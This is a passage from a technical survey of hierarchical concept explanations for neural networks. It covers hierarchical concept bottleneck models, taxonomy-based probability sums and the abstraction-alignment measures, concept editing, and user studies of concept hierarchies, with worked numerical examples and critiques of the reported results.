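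HypCBM's advantage is larger when explanations have to be short. With an average of ten concepts available per decision, it reached 34.6% on ImageNet, compared with 15.5% for the flat model based on the same network. This gain more likely comes from the cone-based scores and the way HyCoCLIP was trained than from the hyperbolic shape of the space. The published settings imply that all the concepts lie within about 0.63 units of the centre, where the circumference of a hyperbolic circle is less than 1% longer than that of a flat circle with the same radius, so there is almost no extra room for large trees.

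### A consistent model with the wrong concepts

Suppose a unit labelled "dog" responds to grass, and the model switches on "animal" whenever "dog" is on. The model's outputs would always be consistent with the hierarchy, but it would detect an animal in a photograph of an empty lawn.

An experiment with HiCEMs separates the effect of the architecture from that of the labels. On a collection of animal photographs, a HiCEM with labels for the discovered sub-concepts had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88 on them. Without those labels, the best-matching units in a HiCEM with the same structure averaged only 0.73. A flat CEM with the labels also reached 0.88. So the sub-concepts got their meaning from the labels, and the hierarchy did not measurably improve how well the model predicted them.

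Those labels are far from arbitrary, but they're often wrong. Hill and colleagues used CLIP to name the sub-concepts they found on ImageNet, then tested the names on 20 people. When asked whether a sub-concept was an example of its parent, participants said yes 61% of the time and said the two were the same another 7% of the time. Hill and colleagues count both as successes, although a concept identical to its parent isn't a sub-concept. When asked whether an image labelled with a sub-concept showed the named thing, participants said yes in 55% of cases and no in 39%. For random images, they said yes in 1% of cases.

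In the coarse-to-fine CBM, the active attributes matched human labels even less closely. Panousis and colleagues measured the overlap as intersection over union, the score that Network Dissection uses for pixels. For single photographs in CUB, the average overlap was about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for a model without the hierarchy. For example, if a bird has 30 labelled attributes and the model activates 30, of which 9 are right, the overlap is 9/51, or about 0.18. The other 42 attributes are mistakes or omissions.

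The class names in the upper level can't be taken literally either. On average, a CUB photograph of one bird activated 50% of the 200 species names, compared with 19% without the link between levels. The attributes that the model discovered for the Sussex spaniel include "devoted to its family" and a typical lifespan, neither of which a photograph can show.

HypCBM's scores aren't always consistent either, although the paper describes them as hierarchically consistent by construction. At the paper's chosen settings, when a child concept was active, its parent was also active 54% of the time on a collection of scenes and 75% of the time on ImageNet. This can happen because scores remain positive for some distance outside a cone, so an image can activate "school" without activating "building". A flat model trained to respect hierarchies, using 20 times as much data, reached 62% on scenes and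 82% on ImageNet.

Xie and colleagues asked 50 people to rate explanations for 35 ImageNet photographs on a scale from 1 to 5. HIL-CBM's explanations averaged 3.39 for helping people understand the classification and 3.38 for accuracy, compared with 2.85 and 2.84 for a flat CBM's. People apparently found the two-level explanations more convincing, but they could judge only whether a concept fit the photograph and the class. Their ratings therefore don't measure whether the unit named after a concept responds to that concept.

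### Does a hierarchy reduce leakage?

Uyterlinde and colleagues offer indirect evidence. On CUB, HypCBM's accuracy peaked at about 150 active concepts and then fell, while the flat models kept improving until they used nearly all of the roughly 300 concepts. The researchers interpret the flat models' continued improvement as leakage, since recognising a bird shouldn't require almost every attribute on the list.

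This is weak evidence about hierarchy. HypCBM sets the scores of many irrelevant concepts to exactly zero, which removes the small differences that a classifier could exploit. A flat model with a similar cut-off might also leak less. The absence of an attribute can also be a legitimate clue, so a model that uses many concepts isn't necessarily leaking.

Other hierarchical designs could leave leakage unchanged or make it worse. Concept Splitting labels some of the hidden information in a CEM's vectors, but a HiCEM still passes vectors to its final step, and these can carry unlabeled information. In the coarse-to-fine CBM, the link between the levels may carry hidden information about the class.

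A more direct test would use images with complete concept labels. Researchers could train one classifier on the true labels alone and another on the true labels plus the model's concept scores or vectors. If the first got 60% right and the second 75%, the extra 15 points would have to come from information beyond the labelled concepts. Running this test on a flat and a hierarchical model with the same concepts would show which leaks more.

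### What these models say about ordinary CNNs

HPnet starts from an ordinary VGG-16, but its training adjusts the convolutional layers to fit a taxonomy. HyCoCLIP's training also rewards a hierarchy, so finding one in either model mostly shows that the training worked.

HIL-CBM provides slightly better evidence, because one version adds its concept layers to a standard ResNet-50. That version predicts broad categories with 81.5% accuracy, which shows that the features of an ordinary convolutional network contain enough information to predict them. But, as with the "mammal" probe, the new layers could have learned only to group specific classes.

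## What does a taxonomy add to a flat list?

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a husky with 35% probability and as a malamute with 30%. A taxonomy adds that both are dogs, so the probability that the photograph shows a dog is at least 65%, higher than for either breed. Researchers hope that such links between concepts will let people choose how detailed an explanation should be, tell harmless mistakes from serious ones, notice contradictions between concepts, search through thousands of concepts, and change related concepts together. Some of these uses need only an existing human-written taxonomy, such as WordNet, while others depend on links between concepts inside the network.

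### From "husky, 35%" to "canine, 80%"

Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, fit a network's outputs to a human taxonomy. They put each class's probability at its place in the taxonomy, then give every category the total for the classes below it. Suppose a classifier's output for one photograph is husky 0.35, malamute 0.30, wolf 0.15, Persian cat 0.10 and sled 0.10:

| Category | Sum | Probability |
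|---|---|---|
| Dog | Husky 0.35 + malamute 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Canine | Dog 0.65 + wolf 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Animal | Canine 0.80 + Persian cat 0.10 | 0.90 |

A taxonomy lets a user choose the level of detail. One expert who tried the method suggested giving the most specific answer whose confidence is above a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.6, the answer here would be "dog", and with a minimum of 0.75 it would be "canine". This is useful only if the probabilities are reliable, meaning that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. A more general answer is safer by definition, because a category that contains every class always gets a probability of 1.

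Adding the probability of "husky" to "dog" works because every husky is a dog. Addition also works for places, since a ski resort in Alberta is also in Canada. Boggust and colleagues use WordNet's part links as well as its kind links. But addition would fail for the parts of objects, because adding the probability of "wheel" to "car" would count every bicycle wheel as evidence of a car.

Totals can also be wrong when a class has more than one parent. Suppose "dog" is under both "canine" and "domestic animal", and both of these are under "animal". The method's published pseudocode adds each child's total to all its parents. "Canine" would get 0.80 and "domestic animal" 0.75 (dog plus Persian cat), so "animal" would get 1.55, which counts "dog" twice. The written definition counts each class below "animal" once and gives the correct 0.90.

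The sums add no information about the network beyond the five probabilities, since anyone with those and a copy of WordNet could calculate them. They also don't show how the network computed the probabilities. A network with a general "dog" concept in a late layer could produce the same five numbers as one that only compares individual breeds. Boggust and colleagues assume that classes a network often confuses are similar in its own system of categories, and they acknowledge that this doesn't help when the network is confidently correct. The sums also can't show at which layer a mistake began, as the graphs for the misclassified tricycle could.

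### Which mistakes are harmless?

A driving system that mistakes a truck for a bus may still behave sensibly, but one that mistakes a truck for the sky may not. Boggust and colleagues use the taxonomy to separate such cases. Their measure, abstraction match, is the amount of uncertainty that disappears when classes are merged into categories. It relies on entropy,

$$H(V) = -\sum_{v \in V} v \ln v ,$$

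which is 0 if one concept has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. If $V_i^h$ contains the values at a specific level $h$ for image $i$, and $V_i^g$ the values at a more general level $g$, the abstraction match over a set of images $D$ is

$$M(g, h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \Big( H(V_i^h) - H(V_i^g) \Big) .$$

The husky photograph has an entropy of 1.47 at the level of classes. Merging the classes into animals (0.90) and artefacts (0.10) lowers the entropy to 0.33, so the match is about 1.15. A photograph with the same five probabilities assigned to husky, teapot, rose, lizard and bus would also have an entropy of 1.47, so a flat list of probabilities would make the two photographs look equally uncertain. But merging the second photograph's classes gives animals 0.45, artefacts 0.40 and plants 0.15, with an entropy of 1.01, so the match is only 0.46.

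Boggust and colleagues applied the measure to a ResNet20, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100. Its 100 classes come in 20 groups of five, which served as the taxonomy. The researchers did the analysis without outside participants. In one photograph, the network split its probability roughly 60/20/20 among three kinds of tree. The split was similar in another photograph, among a shark, a whale and a dolphin, and in a third, among three groups with little in common.

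For photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, merging the five classes into "people" removed 74% of the network's uncertainty. That is far more than chance would explain, because two classes that the network confuses would fall in the same random group of five only 4 times in 99. The network's confusions therefore follow the category "people", though perhaps only because people look alike.

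The network was confident in one class or one group in nearly half of all its decisions, but these decisions included only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, its confidence was split among at least four unrelated concepts. Boggust and colleagues conclude that most mistakes weren't harmless confusions between similar classes.

Even the 18% may include serious mistakes. If the network labels a husky "teapot" with 99% confidence, the decision counts as orderly, because the entropy is low and doesn't depend on the true label. To catch such a mistake, researchers would also have to measure how far the predicted class is from the true one in the taxonomy.

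The distance between two categories in a taxonomy doesn't always match the harm of confusing them. For someone picking mushrooms, confusing a poisonous species with an edible one from the same genus is much worse than confusing a mushroom with a teapot. Taxonomic distance is useful for grading mistakes only if the categories group things that people can treat alike for the task at hand.

### Painters, lawyers and ski resorts

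For a second case study, Boggust and colleagues worked with three language-model experts: a professor, a research scientist and a project manager who builds benchmarks. The task was to judge how specific a model's answers are. They used S-TEST, a benchmark of sentences in which the missing word is a person's occupation, a person's birthplace or the location of something. For the location of the Lake Louise ski resort, for example, the specific answer is "Alberta" and the general one is "Canada".

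S-TEST compares one specific answer with one general answer. Placing the possible answers in WordNet let researchers compare over 1,500 occupation concepts on nine levels. For an artist called Push Button, whom the benchmark labels a composer, one model's answer was "photographer". That answer is wrong, but the model had given all its probability to kinds of artist, so "artist" would have been confident and correct.

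To measure such preferences over many sentences, the researchers compare two parts of the taxonomy, $s_a$ and $s_b$. Subgraph preference is the share of inputs for which the highest value in $s_a$ exceeds the highest value in $s_b$:

$$P(s_a, s_b) = \frac{1}{|D|}\,\Big|\Big\{ i \in D : \max_{n \in s_a} v_{in} > \max_{n \in s_b} v_{in} \Big\}\Big| .$$

In the husky photograph, the highest value among the dog breeds is 0.35 and the highest among the cats is 0.10, so the photograph counts towards a preference for dogs. A comparison of specific and general answers has to use the model's original probabilities, because after the addition "artist" could never score lower than "painter".

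The table shows the occupation results for three of the five models tested, all of them now old:

| Model | Prefers the specific label to the general one | Prefers any more specific answer to any more general one | Prefers a correct answer at any level to every wrong occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 72% | 82% | 1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 71% | 82% | 8% |
| GPT-2 | 57% | 52% | 17% |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that language models strongly prefer specific answers and that the older, two-answer comparison hid this. The BERT and RoBERTa results fit that conclusion, but GPT-2's preference for specific answers fell for occupations and locations when the comparison included more answers. Its preference was strong only for birthplaces, where all five models scored above 98%.

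Set size also matters, because a larger set has more chances to contain the highest value. In the last column, a few correct answers are compared with every other occupation in the benchmark, so low scores are unsurprising. Repeating the comparisons with random sets of the same sizes would show how much of each preference comes from the taxonomy.

The third measure, concept co-confusion, looks for pairs of concepts that receive probability together:

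$$C(n_k, n_l) = \frac{\sum_{i} H(v_{ik}, v_{il})}{\sum_{i} H(0.5,\, 0.5)} .$$

The formula as printed can exceed 1, although its denominator is supposed to be the largest possible entropy for a pair. Husky and malamute, for example, get (0.367 + 0.361)/0.693 = 1.05. More seriously, husky and a class with zero probability still get 0.53. Rescaling each pair of probabilities to add up to 1 would solve both problems, but two classes with a probability of 0.01 each would then count as completely confused.

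With this measure, the experts found some pairs they expected, such as journalist and photographer, and others that surprised them, such as lawyer and painter. They suspected that the surprising pairs came from the training text. They also noticed that "professional" received some probability in all 4,994 sentences, perhaps because phrases like "she is a professional" are so common. Testing these possible explanations would require searching the training text.

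### A check on hospital records

Researchers can also use a taxonomy to examine a dataset before training a network on it. In their third case study, Boggust and colleagues showed 3,372 hospital notes from the MIMIC-III dataset to four specialists, two medical coders and two people who manage the use of medical codes for national health organisations. Each note has labels from ICD-9, an international classification of diseases and procedures. Its hierarchy has 21,116 nodes on seven levels, far too many to inspect as a flat list. They valued each category by counting the note's codes below it, which required no network.

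At the top level, the specialists saw roughly the mix of diagnoses and procedures they expected. At the next level down, one coder noticed many heart and hormonal diseases but very few codes for pregnancy and childbirth. That makes sense for a large hospital, but the two managers worried that a model trained on these records would do badly in a maternity clinic.

The specialists also examined codes that often appeared together. In this setting, a high co-confusion score doesn't mean confusion, since a patient can have both diabetes and high blood pressure. But they found that "other" and "unspecified" codes were frequent, though coders should use these only when the exact disease can't be determined. A model could learn to overuse them too. This finding agrees with a known weakness of ICD-9, since the next version, ICD-10, had already made many codes more specific.

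The seven specialists and language-model experts were interviewed for 30 to 60 minutes and thought aloud while using the tool. Boggust and colleagues say they didn't compare the tool with other methods. The studies show that experts can use a taxonomy to find plausible problems, but not that they find more problems, or find them faster, than with a searchable list.

### Concepts that contradict each other

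Lee and colleagues use "ontological commitment", a term from research on knowledge representation, to say that a network's concepts and relations commit it to certain inferences. The term covers which concepts a system distinguishes and how it relates them, through relations such as "is a subclass of", "is part of" or "is similar to". For example, a system that treats people as movable objects should allow for the possibility of movement whenever it detects a person.

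Such commitments are testable. Suppose separate probes for "dog" and "animal" assign a photograph probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. These probabilities contradict each other, because no photograph can be more likely to show a dog than an animal. This check needs no labels, so researchers could run it on millions of images. A flat list doesn't record that every dog is an animal, so it provides no rule for detecting the contradiction.

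The contradiction doesn't show which probe is wrong, though. The "dog" probe may respond to grass, or the "animal" probe may miss dogs. The check also can't find contradictions in totals calculated by abstraction alignment, because the calculation always makes "animal" at least as probable as "dog". It works only for concepts that the network or its probes predict separately.

Part links give weaker rules. Lee and colleagues' rule that a head implies a person, for example, would fail in a sculpture gallery, so a useful rule for parts would need to specify when it holds.

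Researchers can also look for unintended relations between concepts. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work in which adding the vectors for "wood" and "green" gave roughly the vector for "tree". That relation is sensible, but a high similarity between "apron" and "female" would be a bias. Similarity alone doesn't show that the network uses one concept to infer the other. To test this, researchers could add an apron to photographs of men and measure whether the evidence for "female" rises.

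Once researchers know which rules a network breaks, they could penalise violations during training or adjust the activations afterwards. Lee and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that the rules have to be compatible with what the network can represent, and that nobody had yet shown this approach to work across varied image datasets.

### Changing "round" without losing "car"

Lee and colleagues also warn that editing one concept can have side effects on others. Most photographs of cars show wheels, and wheels are round. If someone replaces "round" with "rectangular" throughout a network, "wheel" will change as well, and so may "car". Researchers who study editing language models call these side effects ripple effects.

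Sometimes a change to one concept should also change related concepts. Suppose a network uses "dog" as evidence for "table", because many tables in its training photographs had dogs nearby. Removing "dog" isn't enough if the network can still use "husky" and "poodle". With a hierarchy of kinds, a user could remove all three together. In HypCBM, switching off "electrical equipment" similarly switched off two related concepts.

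The same rule shouldn't apply upwards. If a user removes "dog" from a photograph of a dog and a cat, "animal" should remain. The taxonomy doesn't settle how much removing "round" should affect "car". A wheel needs to be round, but a car with one square wheel is still recognisably a car, so the effect should be small. Its exact size depends on how heavily the network relies on wheels, which only an experiment can show.

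Editing also requires concepts that researchers can change separately. *CFM* reports an image-captioning example in which removing the "cake" concept took the cake out of a caption but left the drink, and removing "drink" did the reverse. This is evidence that two concepts can be changed independently, but not that changing a parent correctly changes its children.

According to Grandien and colleagues, a hierarchy could let users steer a model by changing one concept instead of finding and updating many. This works only if the links are right. A mistaken link, such as the one from "pool" to billiards, would spread the change to the wrong concept. The researchers recommend checking first that individual concepts make sense, then that the links between them are right, and only then relying on how strongly parents and children respond.

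### Finding one concept among thousands

*CFM*'s main model has 8,192 concepts. Someone looking for a particular one in an unordered list would read about 4,100 entries on average. In a tree where every concept has about 20 children, they could reach any of 8,000 concepts in three choices, reading at most 60 entries.

This assumes that the person takes the right branch every time. If each choice is right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time. The tree also has to contain the right links, and absorption can leave "tennis racket" outside "tennis", so a person who looks there won't find it. A search box would often be faster than either the list or the tree if the person knows what to search for and the concepts have good names.

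A hierarchy can help with the names themselves. In an SAE with nested dictionaries, a specific feature may represent only what its parent leaves out. If "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and its child has (0, 1), the child alone may look most like the word "short-legged". Adding the two gives (1, 1), which is closer to "corgi". For a feature $j$ with direction $d_j$, *CFM* therefore chooses the word $v$, with text vector $t_v$, that maximises

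$$\cos\Big( d_j + \sum_{i \in \text{parents}(j)} d_i + b,\; t_v \Big) ,$$

where $b$ is the SAE's constant. When Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to name concepts in one or two words, their answers were closer to the model's names than random names were. That is a low bar, and it doesn't separate the contribution of the hierarchy from that of the larger vocabulary they used.

Tools for exploring language-model features use hierarchy in different ways. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) groups features into families. Users see each parent with its children and how often they are active together, and can follow arrows that usually lead from general to specific. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents a map at several resolutions. The top level shows selected landmark features, which represent their neighbours but aren't necessarily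 more general than they are. Users can choose a landmark to open the region around it.

Closeness on a map can therefore mislead. In an example from *ConceptViz* (2025), another tool of this type, a user starts from a feature for superheroes and uses the map to find a nearby one that looks related. Testing this second feature on further inputs shows that it responds to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter, but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules.

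### Do the links help people?

In the largest of these user studies, from *CFM*, Wittenmayer and colleagues showed about 1,000 concepts to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each concept was represented by the images that activated it most strongly, with the relevant regions marked. Five people rated each concept from 1 ("not consistent") to 5 ("completely consistent"). More than half of the concepts were rated mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the ratings were at least 3.

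In a similar task, workers rated how related the two concepts in each linked pair were. They rated most pairs as mostly or fully related. But a high rating doesn't show that one concept is a part or a kind of the other, because a car is related to a road as well as to a wheel. GPT-5.5, a language model, therefore judged which concept should be the parent. Among pairs that people had rated as consistent and related, its answer matched the graph's direction about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

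These ratings show that the links in the graph mostly look sensible. They don't show that the links help anyone understand or predict the model, since they don't come from a comparison between people who had the graph and people who had a flat list. The study in *ConceptViz* had a different aim. It had 12 computer science students use the tool to evaluate its components and usability.

Fifty people rated HIL-CBM's two-level explanations about half a point higher than flat ones on a five-point scale. But the two kinds of explanation came from different models and contained different concepts, so the preference could reflect better concepts, more information or the hierarchy.

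An experiment to isolate the effect of the links between concepts would have to show two groups the same concepts, scores and example images, but show the links to only one group. Both groups could then predict the network's answers on new photographs, or look for an error the researchers had planted. Their accuracy and speed would measure the value of a hierarchy better than ratings of how clear it seems.

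### The wrong tree

A human taxonomy can hide the categories that a network uses. Suppose a network recognises little more than the sea, and gives a photograph probabilities of 0.35 for whale, 0.35 for shark and 0.30 for warship. These classes share a category only near the top of WordNet, so the network looks very uncertain. It would look almost certain in a taxonomy with the category "things found at sea". The low abstraction match shows that the network doesn't follow WordNet, but doesn't show which categories it uses instead.

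CIFAR-100 has a milder version of this problem. Its taxonomy puts sharks with fish and whales with aquatic mammals, but gills and blowholes are hard to see in photographs only 32 pixels wide. Boggust and colleagues suggest either training on more detailed images or regrouping the animals by appearance. Regrouping would raise the score without changing the network, so it makes sense only if appearance is what matters for the task. Some of the dataset's groups are arbitrary. Vehicles are divided into "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2" because every group must have exactly five classes.

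Even the sums in the husky example depend on the taxonomy, which treats a wolf as a canine but not a dog. Boggust and colleagues point out that dogs and wolves belong to the same species, and a taxonomy based on species would put both under "dog", raising its probability from 0.65 to 0.80. In Lee and colleagues' alternative, which groups dogs with cats as pets, "pet" would get 0.75 and the wolf would be left out. All of these totals are correct, but they measure the probability of different groups. Membership can also be a matter of degree, since most people consider a schnauzer a better example of a dog than a wolf is.

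People don't necessarily organise concepts in strict trees when they can choose. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026), 20 users explored images and drew maps of the concepts they found, with a median of 28 concepts per map. Sixteen of the maps were too fragmented and shallow to be strict taxonomies, but too structured to be flat lists of tags. Twelve contained at least one unlinked concept, and the meaning of the links was often inconsistent. The study suggests that a single tree isn't the obvious default, but it doesn't show which format explains a network best, because the users were sorting pictures rather than reading explanations of a network.

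Formal taxonomies also favour knowledge that is easy to write down. Boggust and colleagues note that doctors learn from experience to group illnesses in their own ways, so a model that agrees with an official classification may disagree with a good clinician. Formal taxonomies have gaps too. For example, WordNet places Patagonia in Chile but omits the Patagonian town of Coyhaique.

A tree can also be convincing without being faithful to the network. H-SAE produces two neat levels for any network, yet Grandien and colleagues found little meaning in many of its links. They advise using human inspection alongside automatic scores, because the scores don't fully capture whether a hierarchy makes sense to people. But a person can approve a link between "dog" and "animal" without knowing whether the network uses it. The comparison of structured and flat explanations could test for this by showing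 a third group the same concepts in a plausible but false tree. If that group trusted the explanation as much as the group shown the real tree did, their trust would come from the tree's tidiness rather than its accuracy.
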